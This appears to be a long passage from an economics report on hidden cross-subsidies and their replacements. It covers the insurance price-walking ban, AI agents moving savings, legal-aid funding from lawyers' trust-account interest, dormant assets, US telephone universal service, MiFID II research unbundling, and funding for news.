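Actual prices moved the same way. Insurers withdrew many of their introductory discounts, so people who had switched every year got higher quotes, while the rule removed the extra charge for staying. The FCA had forecast that customers as a whole would save £4.2 billion over ten years. This saving is harder to check from average premiums, because they rose steeply in 2022 and 2023 as repairs and replacement cars became more expensive.

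The ban helped loyal customers without their having to do anything, but an agent helps only the person who uses it. Both could affect product quality. Mills points to FCA work on whether stronger price competition leads firms to sell worse products that cost less to provide. An agent that compared prices well but missed policy exclusions would encourage insurers to cut cover.

### Letting an agent move the money

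In the same July 2026 review, Mills estimates that British savers hold £300 billion in low-interest accounts. If better accounts paid 2 percentage points more, moving all the money to them would transfer £6 billion a year from banks to savers.

Most people aren't ready to let software do this. In the review's survey of 5,026 UK adults, 36 per cent said they would use an AI tool that looked at their accounts and made recommendations, 30 per cent would use one that could also act with their permission each time, and 20 per cent would use one that acted alone within goals they had set. Only 13 per cent were willing to give AI tools real-time access to their financial information, which an agent would need to move idle cash promptly. If those people held a proportionate share of the £300 billion, their agents could move £39 billion, and banks would lose about £780 million a year.

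Actual use is lower still. About 32 per cent of adults had looked for, opened or switched a savings account in the previous year, and 15 per cent of those had used AI to help, or about 5 per cent of all adults. For vehicle insurance the figure is about 3 per cent. Another 24 per cent, who were generally older and on lower incomes, said nothing would encourage them to use AI for managing money day to day. The people most likely to keep paying for others' free accounts may therefore include some of those least able to afford it.

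An agent also needs access to a customer's accounts. In May 2026 OpenAI began letting some American users connect their financial accounts to ChatGPT, but Mills says existing payment systems assume a person approves each transaction. It is also unclear who would bear the loss if an agent moved money wrongly. A bank can build an agent into its own app more easily, but it has little reason to recommend a rival's savings account. Mills recommends that the FCA help develop a common protocol for identifying trusted agents and recording what their owners have authorised.

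If those obstacles fell, banks would have to pay more for deposits. A building society that pays 2 per cent on £100 million of savings and lends the money at 5 per cent earns £3 million a year before its other costs. If agents forced it to pay 4 per cent, it would earn £1 million and might charge borrowers more. Some people Mills consulted also warned that instant transfers could make the banking system more fragile. Mills singles out building societies and credit unions for regulators' attention, but treats the continuous movement of money as a theoretical possibility and doesn't estimate how much would move.

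Deposits can already leave a bank quickly without AI agents. Silicon Valley Bank lost more than $40 billion in deposits in one day in March 2023, according to the Federal Reserve's review of its failure. Those customers feared for their money, whereas agents might move deposits in calm times to earn an extra quarter of a percentage point in interest.

### Interest that pays for legal aid

Some idle money pays for public causes directly. Lawyers often hold clients' money for a short time, such as a settlement waiting for a signature. According to the guide *IOLTA Basics*, American lawyers put large sums, or money they will hold for a long time, in accounts that earn interest for the client. They put money that can't practically earn anything for the client in a pooled account, called an IOLTA (Interest on Lawyers' Trust Accounts), and the interest supports legal aid in civil cases.

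At 4 per cent interest, $2,000 held for three weeks earns $4.60, less than it would cost to open a separate account. A thousand such deposits in a pool earn $4,600. In the funding identity, V is the pooled balance, m is the interest rate the bank pays, and s is close to 100 per cent.

Florida's programme collected $260.4 million in 2024–25, according to FFLA, the charity that runs it. Without adjusting for inflation, that is about 70 per cent of what the whole country collected in 2007, the peak before the financial crisis.

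Interest rates have moved legal aid's income from lawyers' trust accounts far more than technology has. Banks base the rates they pay on the Federal Reserve's main rate, according to Law360's *A 'Blank Check' For Legal Aid Gets Harder To Cash*. Before the recession, Texas expected to collect $28 million for 2008. In 2013 it collected $4.2 million, 85 per cent less than that. Nationally, the income fell by more than 67 per cent in the two years after the 2008 crisis (James Moore's *IOLTA Accounts and Nonprofit Compliance* (2026)). The State Bar of California has projected a $60 million drop for 2026.

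Programmes can partly protect themselves. FFLA has put $96 million into a reserve to keep grants steady when rates change. A reserve can cover a few years of low income, but it only delays the effect of a permanent loss. In New Hampshire, the foundation that runs the programme negotiates with banks for higher rates and puts the extra interest into grants (NH Bar Foundation's *NHBF IOLTA Program Talking Points* (2025)).

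AI could cause a permanent loss by making small accounts cheap to run. Suppose a separate account costs $50 to open and manage. At 4 per cent interest, a deposit held for 30 days must exceed about $15,200 to earn the client more than that cost, so smaller sums go into the pool. If software cut the cost to $1, the threshold would fall to about $300. Most of the pooled money might then have to earn interest for clients, even if no client owned an AI agent or asked for the change.

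The law would probably also reduce this funding. In *Brown v. Legal Foundation of Washington* (2003), the US Supreme Court upheld an IOLTA programme because clients lose nothing when their money couldn't have earned them net interest. That reasoning covers fewer deposits as separate accounts become cheaper. A client's own AI agent is less of a threat to the funding for now, because it can't move money out of an account the lawyer controls.

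### Legislators who want the interest

Politicians can also take the money. North Carolina's programme dates from 1983 and uses no state taxes (North Carolina State Bar, *Important Update on the IOLTA Program and 2026 Grant Funding*, 2025). In 2025 legislators froze the income for a year, and legal aid offices closed. In June 2026 the state budget redirected almost all of it away from civil legal aid (Legal Aid of North Carolina, *Statement from LANC on IOLTA Funding*, 2026). This is a counterexample to the argument that money kept off the budget is hard for politicians to take.

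The British government wants a share of such interest too. In January 2026 the Ministry of Justice proposed taking 75 per cent of the interest on pooled client accounts in England and Wales and 50 per cent on individual ones, and putting the money into its central funds rather than reserving it for legal aid (Legal Futures, *Ministry of Justice unveils plan to plunder client account interest*). MPs have since backed such a scheme, which has divided the legal and advice sectors (Rose, 2026, *Divided reaction to MPs' support for client account interest scheme*).

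The plan could reduce the interest it is meant to collect. Banks would cut the rate on client accounts from as much as 3.75 per cent to 1 per cent, according to *Banks “will cut rates” if government takes client account interest* (Hilborne, 2026). At 3.75 per cent, £1 million in a pooled account earns £37,500 a year, of which the government would take £28,125. At 1 per cent it would take £7,500. A law firm that keeps only a quarter of the interest has much less reason to bargain with its bank. The bank therefore keeps most of the difference unless someone else bargains, as the foundation does in New Hampshire.

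The government is also proposing to collect part of the interest on tenants' deposits held in custodial schemes in England, possibly from March 2027 (Loc, 2026, *Government plans to collect interest from tenancy deposits*).

### Forgotten accounts and the charities they support

Britain's Dormant Assets Scheme funds social causes with money whose owners have lost track of it. A bank account can enter the scheme after 15 years without customer activity. The bank must first try to find the owner, and it can then choose to transfer the balance to Reclaim Fund Ltd, a company the Treasury owns. The owner can reclaim the money at any time, so the company keeps a reserve and passes the rest to the National Lottery Community Fund. Grants support work such as youth employment and help for people who struggle to get financial services.

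In the year to March 2025 the scheme received £173.0 million and repaid £26.0 million to owners, according to Reclaim Fund Ltd's *Annual Report and Accounts 2024/25* (2025). It approved £142.8 million for good causes, of which £102.5 million came from transfers. The other £40.2 million was profit built up over two years, which high interest rates had increased, so even this scheme depends partly on interest rates.

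Reclaim Fund Ltd approved a much larger sum, £370.3 million, in 2025/26, according to its *Annual Report and Accounts* for that year. The company attributes the increase to work on how much it needs to hold in reserve, so the figure isn't a guide to future yearly income.

Few owners reclaim their money. By March 2025 they had reclaimed £183.3 million of the £2.16 billion transferred, or about 8.5 per cent. The average reclaimed account held about £870, while the average dormant account holds £108, according to Reclaim Fund Ltd's *Unlocking the potential of dormant assets*. Many people would not spend an afternoon writing to old banks for £108. Reclaim Fund Ltd keeps no customer records, so owners have to ask the firm that held the account or use a tracing service.

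An agent with someone's old emails and addresses could write to all 62 participating firms in minutes. The firms would still have to check the person's identity, which may be slow for a customer who has changed name or address several times. Existing tools already find a lot of lost money. The savings company Moneybox says in its *Annual Report* (2026) that it has reunited people with more than £800 million in lost pensions. That is nearly four times the £208 million that owners had reclaimed from the Dormant Assets Scheme by 2026.

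In its 2024/25 accounts, Reclaim Fund Ltd plans for a scenario in which claims rise because more people learn about dormant money, technology improves, and firms use it to trace the owners of accounts they have already transferred. To allow for this, the company adds 4 percentage points to the share of bank money it expects to repay. If it judged the scenario ten percentage points more likely, it would add another point, or £21.3 million. These figures imply that the company thinks the scenario is about 40 per cent likely and would lead owners to reclaim roughly another 10 per cent of the money. If the scenario became certain, expected repayments would rise by about £128 million. The company had set aside £756.7 million, including the £186.7 million it already expected to repay, so it could probably cover the increase without a Treasury loan.

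Charities would lose more from accounts that never became dormant. The UK government's *Dormant Assets Scheme Strategy* defines a dormant asset as one that a firm can't reunite with its owner "despite reasonable efforts". Better tracing tools would make a more thorough search reasonable, so fewer accounts would qualify as dormant. If banks and agents had found the owners of half the money transferred in 2024/25, the scheme would have received £86.5 million instead of £173.0 million. That would be a success under the scheme's rules, which put returning money to its owners ahead of funding charities.

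## Telephone service and investment research after their subsidies ended

American telephone companies and European stockbrokers have already lost hidden income that paid for services many people valued. Competition eroded the telephone subsidy over two decades, while a new law ended the brokers' arrangement in a single day.

### How long-distance callers paid for rural telephones

Until 1984 AT&T had a monopoly on long-distance calls in the United States and also served most local customers. Small independent companies served many rural areas, where longer wires made each customer more expensive to connect. From the 1950s regulators shifted part of the network's cost from local subscribers to interstate callers.

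The subsidy then grew because new technology kept making long-distance calls cheaper to carry while regulators held the price roughly constant (Brock and Corbett 2012, *The Universal Service Program*). Regulators passed the growing profit to local companies, on terms especially generous to small rural ones.

In 1975 a company called MCI got around AT&T's long-distance monopoly. Its customers dialled a local number to reach MCI, which carried the call to the destination city on its own lines and completed it as another local call. MCI paid nothing towards rural telephones, so it could undercut AT&T, just as a website that carries only car advertisements can undercut a newspaper. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the national regulator, at first prohibited the service but had to allow a modified version after losing in court. The break-up of AT&T in 1984 then opened long-distance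 calling to full competition.

Many analysts expected the subsidy to end there, and the FCC did propose to phase it out. Small telephone companies, state regulators and influential members of Congress objected, so the FCC kept most of it as an access charge that long-distance companies had to pay local ones for every minute of a call. In 1984 the charges averaged just over 17 cents of the 30 cents a minute that long-distance companies collected from callers.

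Access charges survived only because the FCC treated a call to a long-distance company as legally different from a local call, even where the two were technically identical. Without that distinction, every long-distance company would have used cheap local connections, as MCI had. The FCC also cut the subsidy to large local companies over the next ten years. Long-distance prices mostly fell, and local prices rose every year. To keep poorer households connected, the FCC created Lifeline, which discounted their monthly bills. Lifeline was better targeted than the older subsidy, which paid a company serving a wealthy mountain resort as much as one with similar costs serving poor customers.

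By the early 1990s new companies were running optical fibre straight to large business customers, and mobile phones offered another way to avoid the local monopoly. Congress opened the whole industry to competition in 1996 and required every company that carried calls between states to contribute to universal service. The Universal Service Fund has collected those contributions since 1998. Companies may add the cost to their customers' bills, and most do, so a subsidy once included in the price of a call is now often a separate charge.

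### A fixed cost on a shrinking trade

The fund paid out $8.45 billion in 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Universal Service Fund Contribution Base* (2026). The money supports rural networks, Lifeline, internet access for schools and libraries, and rural health care. President Clinton's administration wanted to connect schools to the internet but couldn't get the money through the ordinary budget, so its allies in the Senate wrote a vague provision for it into the 1996 law.

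Each quarter the FCC sets the rate it charges companies by dividing the fund's expected costs by their expected revenue from interstate and international calls. When V in the funding identity falls, the FCC can therefore keep F steady by raising the rate.

| Period | Revenue subject to the charge, per year | Paid out per year | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 | $80.6bn | $4.0bn | about 6% |
| 2004 | $76.3bn | $5.7bn | about 9% |
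| Late 2026 | $27.6bn | $8.45bn (in 2025) | 42.0% |

*Financing Universal Telephone Service* (Webre, 2005), a paper for the Congressional Budget Office, gives the revenue for 2000 and 2004. The last revenue figure is four times the $6.91 billion for the fourth quarter in *Federal Universal Service Support Mechanisms Quarterly Contribution Base* (2026), by USAC, the non-profit company that runs the fund. The 42 per cent rate is higher than payments divided by revenue because the revenue includes the fees that customers pay, which the FCC deducts before it applies the rate.

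In the early years the rate rose mainly because the fund spent more. Between 2000 and 2003 its payments grew by 32 per cent, while the revenue fell by only 5 per cent. More recently the rate has risen mainly because the revenue has shrunk. It went from 17.9 per cent in the second quarter of 2016 to 37.0 per cent ten years later, though payments stayed fairly stable. It will reach a record 48.3 per cent in early 2027, according to *USF Contribution Factor to Hit Record 48.3% in First Quarter of 2027* (Neenan, 2026). A customer whose bill includes $10 of interstate calls could then pay another $4.83 for the fund.

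Companies now report less revenue from voice calls and more from services such as broadband, which are exempt from the charge. But some of the fall in the base since 2004 comes from a change in definition, because in 2004 the base included part of the revenue from broadband over telephone lines. The FCC has widened the charge before, by counting a growing share of mobile revenue and by including internet telephone services in 2006.

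A rising rate could drive away the customers who still pay it. If the fund needs $8 billion, it has to charge 20 per cent when revenue is $40 billion and 40 per cent if revenue falls to $20 billion, and each increase makes untaxed substitutes more attractive. Webre gives a reason to think this spiral is fairly weak. Someone on a flat-rate plan pays the same fee however many calls they make, so the fee doesn't discourage another call. People probably moved to messaging and video apps mostly because they liked them.

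The charge was still a costly way to raise money in 2005. Webre cites estimates that each dollar collected cost the economy another $0.64 to $1.47 by changing what people bought, though he thinks these figures are probably too high.

Congress could pay for the fund from general taxes, but companies that build rural networks would then depend on a yearly budget vote. It could instead extend the charge to broadband, which would spread the cost over far more revenue but raise broadband bills. Network companies want online services to contribute too, but the companies that run those services say they already invest heavily in networks. Auctions of radio frequencies raise large sums, but at irregular intervals.

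### The fund in court

Consumers' Research, an advocacy group, argued that Congress had given the FCC unlimited power to tax, and that the FCC had then handed that power to a private company, USAC. A federal appeals court, the Fifth Circuit, agreed in 2024, but the Supreme Court reversed it by six votes to three in June 2025 (Congressional Research Service, *FCC v. Consumers' Research*, 2025). The law requires the FCC to collect an amount "sufficient" to support universal service, and the majority read that word as setting both a minimum and a maximum. It also held that USAC only advises the FCC, which makes the decisions. It left open a possible challenge to the funding for schools, libraries and health care. The dissenting justices thought that a tax needed a stated rate or a cap on the total.

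Sixteen months later, on 15 October 2026, the Fifth Circuit ruled that the FCC had broken a 1945 law on government corporations by creating USAC without specific permission from Congress. The court cancelled the fund's 38.1 per cent rate for the last quarter of 2025. The ruling covers only that quarter, but Consumers' Research has challenged every later rate, and the same reasoning would apply to those, according to *Fifth Circuit Rules the FCC Lacked Authority to Create USAC* (Lide and Stokes, 2026).

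On 30 November the FCC asked all 17 of the court's judges to rehear the case. It warned that the ruling, due to take effect the following week, could disrupt the fund immediately (Neenan, 2026, *FCC, Others Appeal Fifth Circuit Ruling Against USF Administrator*). Congress could fix this particular fault by authorising USAC. Companies have to keep paying in the meantime.

### When commissions paid for analysts' reports

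Stockbrokers employ analysts who write reports forecasting companies' profits and recommending whether to buy or sell their shares. Until 2018 European fund managers seldom paid for these reports directly. They sent their trades to the brokers whose research they liked, and the commission covered both the trade and the research. Suppose a manager buys £10 million of shares and pays a commission of 0.1 per cent, or £10,000. If the trade costs £3,000 to carry out, the other £7,000 pays for research. The commission comes out of the fund, so its investors pay for the research without seeing a price.

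Investment research has some features of a public good. A client can repeat the main conclusion to someone who never paid, which makes research hard to sell on its own. Bundling it with trading avoided this problem, but it also gave fund managers a reason to trade through a favoured broker at their investors' expense. It probably also paid for more reports on the same large companies than anyone needed.

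A European law, the second Markets in Financial Instruments Directive (MiFID II), ended the arrangement on 3 January 2018. Managers had to pay for research separately, either from their own profits or from a research budget agreed with clients. Most used their own profits, and the FCA found that research budgets fell by about 20 to 30 per cent.

### Fewer analysts and better forecasts

*Research unbundling and market liquidity* (Fu, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2023) followed 1,132 British companies from 2015 to 2020. On the London Stock Exchange's Main Market, the average company had 9.1 analysts before the change in the law and 8.0 afterwards, a fall of 12 per cent. This comparison can't separate the law's effect from an existing decline, and a Risk Control study for the European Commission found that coverage of European shares had already been falling for several years.

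Comparisons with companies outside Europe deal with that problem better. Fang, Hope and colleagues (2020), in *The Effects of MiFID II on Sell-Side Analysts, Buy-Side Analysts, and Firms*, used American and Canadian companies to estimate what would have happened without the law, and found that European companies lost analysts and became more likely to lose all of them. By February 2019, 334 companies had no coverage left, according to Euromoney's *More than 300 European firms have lost all sell-side coverage*.

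The studies disagree about which companies lost the most analyst coverage. Fang and colleagues found larger losses at small companies and at those with few institutional shareholders, whereas Lang, Pinto and Sul (2019), in *MiFID II unbundling and sell side analyst research*, found the largest falls at big, old and well-covered ones. Part of the difference may lie in what each loss means, since going from 25 analysts to 22 matters little to a company, but losing its only analyst leaves it with no independent forecast.

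The remaining research improved. Fang and colleagues found that forecasts became more accurate even when they followed the same analysts over time, so the improvement did not come only from brokers dismissing the weakest ones. Share prices also moved more when analysts changed a recommendation. Yifeng Guo and Lira Mota also found fewer but better forecasts, and attribute the improvement to stronger competition. Once managers had to justify each purchase, reports that repeated others were hard to sell.

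Fund managers also hired more analysts of their own, who asked more questions in companies' calls with investors. This in-house work replaced some of the lost research. But a broker's report reaches hundreds of clients and often the press, while a fund manager keeps its analysts' findings private and trades on them.

### Companies that pay for their own coverage

Small companies on AIM, London's lighter-regulated market, did better than expected. Their coverage rose by 6.3 per cent, though only from about 1.5 analysts each, and the forecasts became noticeably more accurate. Fu and colleagues give two reasons. Some analysts moved from large companies with many analysts to small ones with few. AIM also requires every company to keep a nominated adviser, a firm that guides it through the market's rules and often publishes research on it.

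The company being studied therefore helps pay for the research. Advisers have a reason to favor their clients, so investors should read these reports with some suspicion. The reports still seem useful, since companies' shares became easier to trade after their advisers published research.

Shares became harder to trade on the Main Market, where companies do not need such an adviser. Fang and colleagues also found some evidence of this across Europe, but drew no strong conclusion because other events could have caused it.

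In a 2021 survey by the broker Peel Hunt and a body representing smaller listed companies, both of which wanted looser rules, 70 per cent of institutional investors said the law had hurt smaller British companies. In 2022 regulators let managers pay jointly for trading and research on smaller companies, which Britain defined as those worth under £200 million and the EU as those worth under €1 billion. Britain extended this to companies of any size in August 2024, provided that managers set a research budget and disclose the cost. A similar EU change took effect in June 2026. The new rules allow joint payment but don't require it, and managers who have spent years telling clients that research is free to them may be reluctant to start charging again.

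### Why research matters to people who never read it

A dealer who buys and sells shares loses money to customers who know more about the company. This risk is greater when there is little public research, so the dealer widens the gap between its buying and selling prices. Suppose it used to buy at 99p and sell at 101p, and now buys at 98p and sells at 102p. A pension fund that buys about £1 million of the shares and later sells them while the dealer's prices are unchanged loses about £40,000 instead of £20,000. The fund's members bear that loss even if they never use investment research.

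An index fund, which buys every share on a list, relies on research even more. It accepts the prices other investors set and pays for hardly any of the work behind them.

In 1980 the economists Sanford Grossman and Joseph Stiglitz explained why share prices can never be entirely right. If a share's price already reflected everything a researcher could find out, anyone could learn it from the price, and nobody would pay for research. But without research, no information would get into the price. The market can reach equilibrium only if prices are wrong by enough to cover the cost of research.

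Their model gives the size of the error. Investors can pay a cost c to learn something about a share, and a measures how much they dislike risk. When some investors pay and others don't, neither group does better than the other only if

Var(u | price) ÷ Var(u | research) = e^(2ac)

Here u is the share's eventual payoff. The numerator is the uncertainty about u, measured as variance, for an investor who sees only the price, and the denominator is the same measure for an investor who has paid for research. If a × c is 0.1, investors who rely on the price face 22 per cent more variance than those who have paid for research. If research costs a tenth as much, the difference is 2 per cent.

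AI that cuts the cost of research should therefore make prices more accurate, even though each researcher earns less from mispricing. Newspapers' reporting costs, by contrast, did not fall when Craigslist took their advertising. An AI system could cheaply read the accounts of all 334 companies that lost their analysts. It would save less on finding facts that nobody has written down, such as what customers think of a company's new product.

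The model also depends on some people trading for reasons unrelated to information, such as selling shares to buy a house. These trades hide the researchers' trades and provide the researchers' profit, much as casual bettors do for computer teams in racing pools.

### What trading software has done to prices

Earlier automation of trading mostly improved markets. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (Aldridge, 2026) reviews evidence that trading algorithms narrowed the gap between buying and selling prices and made quoted prices more informative. High-frequency traders, whose programs act in microseconds, tended to push prices towards their lasting level and away from temporary errors. They worsened the sudden fall in American share prices in the Flash Crash of May 2010, though they did not start it.

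Some trading profits come from speed rather than research. When news raises a share's value, the first program to reach the exchange can buy at the old price before the dealer withdraws it. Trading a microsecond sooner adds no new information to the market. Dealers cover their losses on these trades by widening the spread between their buying and selling prices, which ordinary investors pay.

More accurate prices don't necessarily benefit small investors either. In 2020 Taiwan's stock exchange replaced its frequent auctions with continuous trading. The share prices of small and medium-sized companies became more accurate, but faster traders took more of the gains, and individual investors in smaller companies lost more.

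Trading programs that learn may also keep some information out of prices. Winston Dou, Itay Goldstein and Yan Ji simulated markets in which informed traders used reinforcement learning, which improves by trial and error. Without any agreement, the programs learned to trade less aggressively on their information. Their profits stayed high and prices became less accurate. The effect may be smaller in real markets, which have many more traders, any of whom can profit by trading more aggressively. Evidence on fast trading programs is also a limited guide to AI that can investigate a company.

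### Why the telephone money lasted longer

The telephone subsidy never stopped, because the FCC could regulate every new competitor. Access charges began nine years after MCI's service did, and the fund began collecting fourteen years after that, so each replacement was ready before the old source ran out. Publishers lost more than two-thirds of their classified revenue in nine years, and no regulator could charge Craigslist. European brokers had warning of the new law, but the law provided no substitute income.

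Telephone customers also kept paying, through a charge with a different name, while the cost of research moved to fund managers, who had a reason to economise. A fund manager that pays for research out of its own profits saves £7,000 by cancelling a £7,000 report. Coverage held up on AIM, where every company must hire an adviser. That requirement probably explains only part of this, since analysts were also moving there from larger companies.

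Neither replacement collects money from everyone who benefits. The telephone fund now pays mostly for internet connections but collects from voice calls. Joint payment for research collects from managers who choose shares, but not from index funds, which use the resulting prices. Congress could extend the telephone charge to broadband, though this would raise internet bills. A charge on index funds would be harder to design because a regulator would have to decide which analysts should receive the money.

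## Replacement funding for news

Newspapers have no equivalent of the compulsory charge on telephone companies to make up for their lost advertising revenue, so publishers, donors and governments have tried a series of partial replacements. According to Netanel's *Failing to Save the Press* (2025), US newspapers' yearly advertising revenue fell by $34.4 billion between 2002 and 2022, or about $100 for every American.

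Replacing the lost reporting would cost much less than the revenue newspapers lost, because most of that revenue went on paper, presses, delivery, sales staff and profit. Pew Research Center counted about 71,000 newspaper newsroom employees in 2008 and 31,000 in 2020. Rehiring 40,000 people at $100,000 each, including benefits, would take $4 billion a year, or about $12 per US resident. Even a source that raised that much would fail if the money went to celebrity magazines instead of council reporting, if the payer could influence the coverage, or if the payments stopped after three years.

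### Readers who pay

American newspapers now earn more from readers than from advertisers, mainly because advertising has shrunk. Pew estimated reader revenue at $11.6 billion in 2022 and advertising revenue at $9.8 billion. Readers paid about $11 billion in 2000, but consumer prices rose by about 70 per cent between then and 2022, so reader revenue fell by more than a third after inflation.

The New York Times shows how well subscriptions can work for a paper with a national audience. Its revenue in the year to September 2024 was $2.54 billion, about 5 per cent more than in 2023. Many subscribers buy a bundle of news, puzzles, recipes and sports coverage, so someone who joins for the crossword helps to pay for foreign correspondents. Netanel counts only a handful of established publishers that have made a similar recovery, including Le Monde, Die Zeit and the Guardian. Most digital subscriptions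 go to a few national titles, often at heavily discounted prices.

Local papers struggle because a story costs the same to report no matter how few people live nearby. Suppose that 5 per cent of households in any place will pay $120 a year for local news. Subscriptions in a city of 400,000 households then bring in $2.4 million, enough to pay 24 reporters $100,000 each. In a town of 8,000 households they bring in $48,000, less than half of one reporter's salary. The Boston Globe, with about a quarter of a million digital subscribers, is in a position like the city's, while most American county papers are in a position like the town's.

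Subscriptions free a newspaper from dependence on advertisers and governments, though a publisher may hesitate to print what its subscribers dislike. They also depend on a market friction, customers' inattention. The economists Liran Einav, Benjamin Klopack and Neale Mahoney used payment-card records to study popular subscription services and estimated that inattention raised sellers' revenue by 14 to more than 200 per cent. If news subscribers are anything like those customers, an AI agent that cancelled subscriptions its owner no longer read would reduce this income too.

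### Gifts and non-profit newsrooms

Donors can pay for reporting that benefits people who will never subscribe. The largest American effort, Press Forward, began in 2023 when a group of foundations promised $500 million over five years. That is $100 million a year, or about 30 cents per American, and would pay for roughly 1,000 reporters. The Institute for Nonprofit News, the trade body for non-profit newsrooms, estimates that they had a total income of around $500 million in 2022, about half of it from foundations.

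Much of this money goes to accountability reporting. Mississippi Today, a non-profit site, won a Pulitzer Prize in 2023 for its series on the misuse of millions of dollars in state welfare money. Mississippi is one of the poorest states in the country, and subscriptions alone would probably not have supported the work.

Philanthropy is less reliable over time and across places. Wealthy donors tend to live in big cities, and a foundation that cares about health or climate may pay for a health or climate reporter when the town needs someone to cover the planning committee. Grants also end. Houston Landing, in one of America's largest cities, opened in 2023 with about $20 million in pledges and closed in May 2025 without having found enough other income.

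### Licence fees and press subsidies

Other rich democracies spend far more public money on media than the United States ever has. According to Netanel, Denmark and Finland spend nearly $100 per person on public media, the United Kingdom more than $80 and Japan almost $60. Most of this money pays for drama, sport and entertainment as well as news, so the figures aren't directly comparable with the $12.

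A small part of the British money pays for reporting very close to what the newspapers lost. The BBC spends about £8 million a year on roughly 165 reporters who cover councils, or less than £50,000 each. Local news companies employ them, and other local outlets can use their stories. But the scheme depends on the BBC's finances, and the BBC's charter expires at the end of 2027.

Norway has subsidised newspapers since 1969. The production grant costs about 400 million kroner a year, or roughly $7 per person, and goes mainly to small local papers and to papers that compete with a larger rival in the same market. A formula sets most of the payments, so ministers have little chance to reward friendly coverage. About 40 per cent of Norwegians pay for online news, one of the highest shares in the world. The subsidy evidently hasn't stopped people from paying for news, though this doesn't show that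 it encourages them to.

Canada subsidizes newsroom pay by letting qualifying publishers claim 35 per cent of the first C$85,000 of each newsroom employee's salary. A newspaper with ten journalists earning C$70,000 each receives C$245,000, enough to pay three and a half more. It could hire more journalists, or it might keep only the ten it would have employed anyway and add the money to its profit. Until 2023 the rate was 25 per cent, with a lower maximum salary, and Parliament set the higher rate for only four years.

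### The end of federal money for American public broadcasting

The loss of federal funding for public broadcasting in the United States shows that public money may not last. The Corporation for Public Broadcasting (CPB), a private non-profit that Congress created in 1967, distributed federal money to local radio and television stations. Its last appropriations were $535 million a year, about $1.60 per person. Congress approved the money two years in advance so that politicians who disliked a programme could not quickly punish the broadcaster.

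In July 2025 Congress cancelled $1.1 billion that it had already approved for the Corporation for Public Broadcasting for the next two years. The corporation wound down, and its board voted in January 2026 to dissolve it. The national networks, NPR and PBS, got most of their income elsewhere and kept going. Some small rural stations had relied on the corporation for half of their budgets or more, and an emergency fund from foundations covered only part of the gap.

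The Corporation for Public Broadcasting lasted 58 years, longer than most of the replacements in this section are likely to last. Before Congress cut its funding, Netanel cited it as evidence that a public funder could be insulated from partisan interference. In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, the law professor Hannah Bloch-Wehba shares Brooks and colleagues' distrust of yearly appropriations and suggests that an excise tax might better protect such a body. It might, but Congress also meant to protect the corporation by funding it two years in advance. North Carolina's legislators took the interest on lawyers' trust accounts that paid for legal aid, even though that money had never come from taxes.

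### Making platforms pay

Publishers have also asked governments to make Google and Meta, Facebook's owner, pay for the news that appears on their services. A platform needs any one publisher less than that publisher needs the platform. If a search engine that shows 100 news sites drops one, its users barely notice, but the site may lose much of its audience. When Germany gave publishers a right to charge for extracts, most of them granted Google a free licence to stay in Google News. The European Union created a similar right in 2019. In France, Google again asked for free licences until the competition authority ordered it to negotiate, and in 2024 the authority fined it €250 million for breaking its promises.

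Australia made a stronger threat with a 2021 law that would have sent platforms to compulsory arbitration if they did not strike deals with news organisations. Google and Facebook avoided arbitration by signing agreements, and reportedly paid the equivalent of $150 million in the first year, nearly $6 per Australian. Recipients included News Corp, Nine, the Guardian's Australian newsroom, 160 regional newspapers that bargained together, and the public broadcaster, the ABC. The ABC said it had used its share to place more than 50 extra journalists outside the big cities.

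Because the contracts are secret, researchers can't compare newsrooms that received more money with those that received less, as Seamans and Zhu compared newspapers that Craigslist hurt more with those it hurt less. Publishers' own statements are almost the only evidence of how much reporting the money paid for. Bloch-Wehba adds that large companies appear to have benefited disproportionately and aren't required to hire reporters. Michael Ewens, Arpit Gupta and Sabrina Howell found that newspapers bought by private-equity firms employed fewer reporters and editors and gave less of their coverage to local government, so extra income for such owners might well not reach the newsroom.

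The money didn't last either, as Meta announced in February 2024 that it would not renew its Australian deals. After Canada passed a similar law, Meta removed all news from Facebook and Instagram there in 2023 and has kept it off. The Media Ecosystem Observatory, a Canadian research group, found that after a year news outlets had lost about 85 per cent of their engagement on the two services, and almost a third of the local outlets once active on social media had stopped posting. Google won a five-year exemption from the law by promising C$100 million a year to a fund for publishers, about C$2.40 per Canadian.

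Google tested how much news matters to its business by removing European news articles from the results of 1 per cent of users in nine countries, starting in November 2024. It reported no measurable effect on its advertising revenue. Google had an obvious interest in that result, but Meta's willingness to drop news in Canada also suggests that news adds little to platforms' revenue.

California's version was weaker still. Lawmakers withdrew a bill in August 2024 after Google offered at least $55 million over five years and the state promised at least $70 million. The following year the state cut its first payment from $30 million to $10 million.

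### Australia's second attempt

In August 2026, Australia's parliament passed a law that requires Meta, Google, TikTok and LinkedIn to pay a levy of 2.5 per cent of their local advertising revenue unless they strike deals with eight news businesses (Stan, 2026, *Meta, Google, TikTok, and LinkedIn now face an Australian news law*). The levy applies whether or not they carry news, so a platform can't avoid it by blocking news, as Meta did in Canada. A company with A$2 billion of Australian advertising revenue would owe A$50 million. Money it spends on deals with publishers reduces the levy.

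AdNews' *News Bargaining Incentive passes parliament* (2026) describes several rules that favour smaller newsrooms. When the government distributes the levy, it counts each journalist who works in the regions or at a small or medium-sized publisher as 1.2 journalists. Publishers and start-ups with less than A$150,000 of yearly revenue can apply for grants. According to AdNews' *Last minute News Bargaining Incentive tweaks 'a meaningful improvement'* (2026), the government proposed a week before the vote to cap each outlet's share of a platform's payment at 17 per cent, but returned the cap to 25 per cent after Nine and News Corp objected.

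The law fixes the weakness that let Meta leave, but it doesn't cover AI companies. If people ask a chatbot instead of searching Google, the advertising subject to the levy may shrink, much as telephone revenue did when people moved to untaxed services.

### What AI companies pay

AI companies also pay some publishers, by contract rather than law. Rob Kelly, who tracks these agreements, had counted 99 by September 2026, according to The Media Copilot's *What 99 AI licensing deals reveal about the future of publishing* (2026). The contracts cover training less often, and publishers increasingly sell access to current articles that a model can use to answer questions.

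OpenAI has deals with about 35 publishers and Perplexity's programme includes around 20, according to *Mapping publisher value in the AI marketplace* (Price, 2026). News Corp's agreement with OpenAI is worth an estimated $250 million over five years. People Inc., a magazine company, gets at least $16 million a year from OpenAI, and Amazon reportedly pays The New York Times about $20 million. News Corp has since signed a contract with Meta for up to $50 million a year, and OpenAI's deals with India's two largest newspaper groups may be worth $5 million and $3 million, according to *Who's suing AI and who's signing latest* (Tobitt, 2026).

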